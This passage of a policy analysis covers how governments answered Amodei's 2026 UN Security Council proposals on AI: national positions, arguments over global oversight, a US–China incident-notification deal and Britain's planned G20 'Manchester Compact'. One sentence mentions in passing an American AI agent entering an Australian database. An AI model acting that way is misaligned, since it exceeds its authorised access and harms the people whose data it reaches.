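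Britain, usually America's closest ally, took nearly the opposite view. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" not to rely on them alone to prevent disaster. 尚 and 谭 report that he argued people would get AI's full benefits only once regulation was in place. Britain plans to use the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the General Assembly he would put AI at the centre of that presidency and seek one set of global principles and standards. In NTB's *Burnham*, he calls Britain an "honest broker" with ties to Washington, Brussels and Beijing.

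France preferred to act through the UN. Jean-Noël Barrot told the Council that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules and create a global mechanism within the UN. His proposal is close to what Amodei wanted but goes further in one respect, because Amodei didn't ask for a new institution. President Macron also said that every region should build its own AI and be able to audit the systems it uses, "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". France therefore wants models tested partly so that it can be independent of American companies like Anthropic.

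China supports global AI rules but distrusts the people most likely to write them. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on Fu Cong's speech says he wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and called for a broadly supported framework as soon as possible. It says he also wanted better emergency response, cooperation across borders, and a firm stand against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Of the reported replies, Fu's speech comes closest to endorsing Amodei's narrow agreements. The News International adds that China wanted technology companies to accept public oversight.

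But much of Fu's speech was about the United States, which he did not name. He attacked "digital hegemony" and said every country had the right to choose its own AI. He was presumably referring to American controls on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei has publicly supported those controls for years, so officials in Beijing may well suspect that his verification scheme is meant to protect an American lead. China also has its own venue to offer, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

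Russia wants humans to control AI, but it wants each state to decide how. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that any international dialogue should be based on consensus and take place between governments. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports that the Russian mission objected more sharply, seeing a high risk that the Western group in the Council would impose its self-interested approach on everyone else at the expense of more inclusive forums. Russia may fear that France and Britain will use Council meetings to settle the vocabulary before other countries join in. It can't be worried about a binding rule, since it can veto any resolution.

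The United States and Russia both want decisions to stay with national governments, while France and China want the UN to play a leading role, so the governments did not split into their usual blocs.

Among the elected members, Liberia most clearly supported dealing with AI in the Council itself. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that a technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", The News International reports. He also warned against too much regulation and too little. In the AP story carried by ABC News, he said that "the cost of today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia's view carries some weight because the country had needed the Council's help with Ebola.

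### The case against global structures, and the case for them

The American case is stronger than "we are winning", the argument in the quotations from Trump and Kratsios. A careful defender would cite the Soviet weapons programme, which a ban without inspectors helped hide while restraining the countries that obeyed it. If AI verification is as immature as Baker and colleagues found, a treaty signed now might have the same effect. The United States would also find it harder to cheat than China would, because American lawsuits, journalists and whistleblowers could expose violations.

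The defender could add that American law already covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Congress can regulate them without Russia's agreement. A global body would need the consent of governments that use AI to watch and censor their own people, and those governments would want something in return. The body would also be slow, and its rules might be written for the models of 2026 and make no sense by 2028. Meanwhile, patients would wait longer for medicines that AI could help find.

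The first argument for global structures is that AI can affect people who have no vote in the country that regulates it. An American agent entered an Australian database, but Australians can't vote for the Congress that regulates its maker. American law also can't reach a Chinese developer. If governments regulate only at home, each has to guess what the other is building, and will tend to overestimate because underestimating a rival is more dangerous. Even imperfect inspections can reduce the pressure to overestimate. The missile inspectors of 1988 couldn't see everything, but they made the two sides less likely to assume the worst.

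Guterres offered another argument two months later, in a speech to the Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account". These examples support common standards more strongly than they support a global regulator. All three fields have international standards, but national regulators do most of the enforcing. An aviation authority, for example, can ground an aircraft without asking the UN.

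The American case is strong against a world AI authority with power over companies, but Amodei didn't propose one. It has much less force against a shared testing method or a duty to warn other countries, because neither requires the United States to hand over any decision. Its force against verification falls in between, because verification would bring foreign inspectors, or at least foreign devices, into American data centres. A government could reasonably refuse that until the methods protect trade secrets and detect cheating. That is a reason to fund research on these methods now, because countries can't negotiate a treaty that relies on them until they exist.

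### What followed by December 2026

The clearest result came outside the Council. Just before Amodei spoke, the United States and China were known only to have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation had described "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" as one of the week's main developments. The deal covers the two countries with the most advanced models. Because it needs no new institution, Washington could accept it without contradicting Kratsios.

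Notices between two governments are a small part of what Amodei wanted, because they provide no way to test models or verify promises. Their usefulness will depend on whether either side reports an embarrassing incident that the other would not have discovered. Military hotlines have a mixed record. China has sometimes left American calls unanswered in a crisis, as it did after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

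A smaller coalition also formed two days before the Council met, when Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI. NTB reports that more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. A group like this can agree on standards quickly, but it can't produce the agreement Amodei wants, which "all countries" would support. Without the United States or China, it also covers few of the companies that build frontier models.

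On 24 November, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. The first two are close to Amodei's second and third proposals, though Guterres wanted states to build on the UN's existing scientific panel and dialogue. He also went beyond the September meeting's unusually narrow focus, spending much of the speech on autonomous weapons, disinformation and the resources that data centres consume.

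China's reply in November shows how hard the bargaining would be. In Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu defends every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and warns against "overstretching the concept of national security". Developing countries have long complained, similarly, that richer members of the Biological Weapons Convention restrict exports even though the treaty promises peaceful exchange in biology. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would reopen that dispute, because restricting models that help with weapons may also restrict models that help with vaccines.

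Neither meeting is known to have led to a resolution or an agreed Council statement on frontier AI. By early December, no government seems to have formally proposed Amodei's biological weapons ban. This is a little surprising, since no state spoke against the idea and the United States had shown an interest in enforcing the convention. One explanation is that a bare ban adds too little for diplomats to pursue it, while one that imposed real duties would start the arguments over open models and inspections.

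Britain went furthest with the rest of the agenda. On 30 November Burnham said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
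- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails cover both of Amodei's risks, as well as testing and incident reporting. Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier, though Britain announced the G20 plan in September and presumably didn't get it from him. The guardrails let experts check on developers but include no way for states to check on each other, such as China on the United States.

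The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That expertise is more useful than a declaration, because many governments have nobody who can test a frontier model. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, none of which has a formal veto there. But it works by consensus and can't bind its members, so Burnham will need the agreement of the American government, which told the Council it wanted no new global structure.

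Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank that studies conflict, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN wasn't "in the driver's seat" on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". The Council's presidency passes to Liberia in December 2026 under the alphabetical rotation, and Brown could then call another meeting on AI without anyone's permission. Denmark and Greece, two of the four members that promised in 2025 to keep following AI's security risks, leave the Council at the end of that month.
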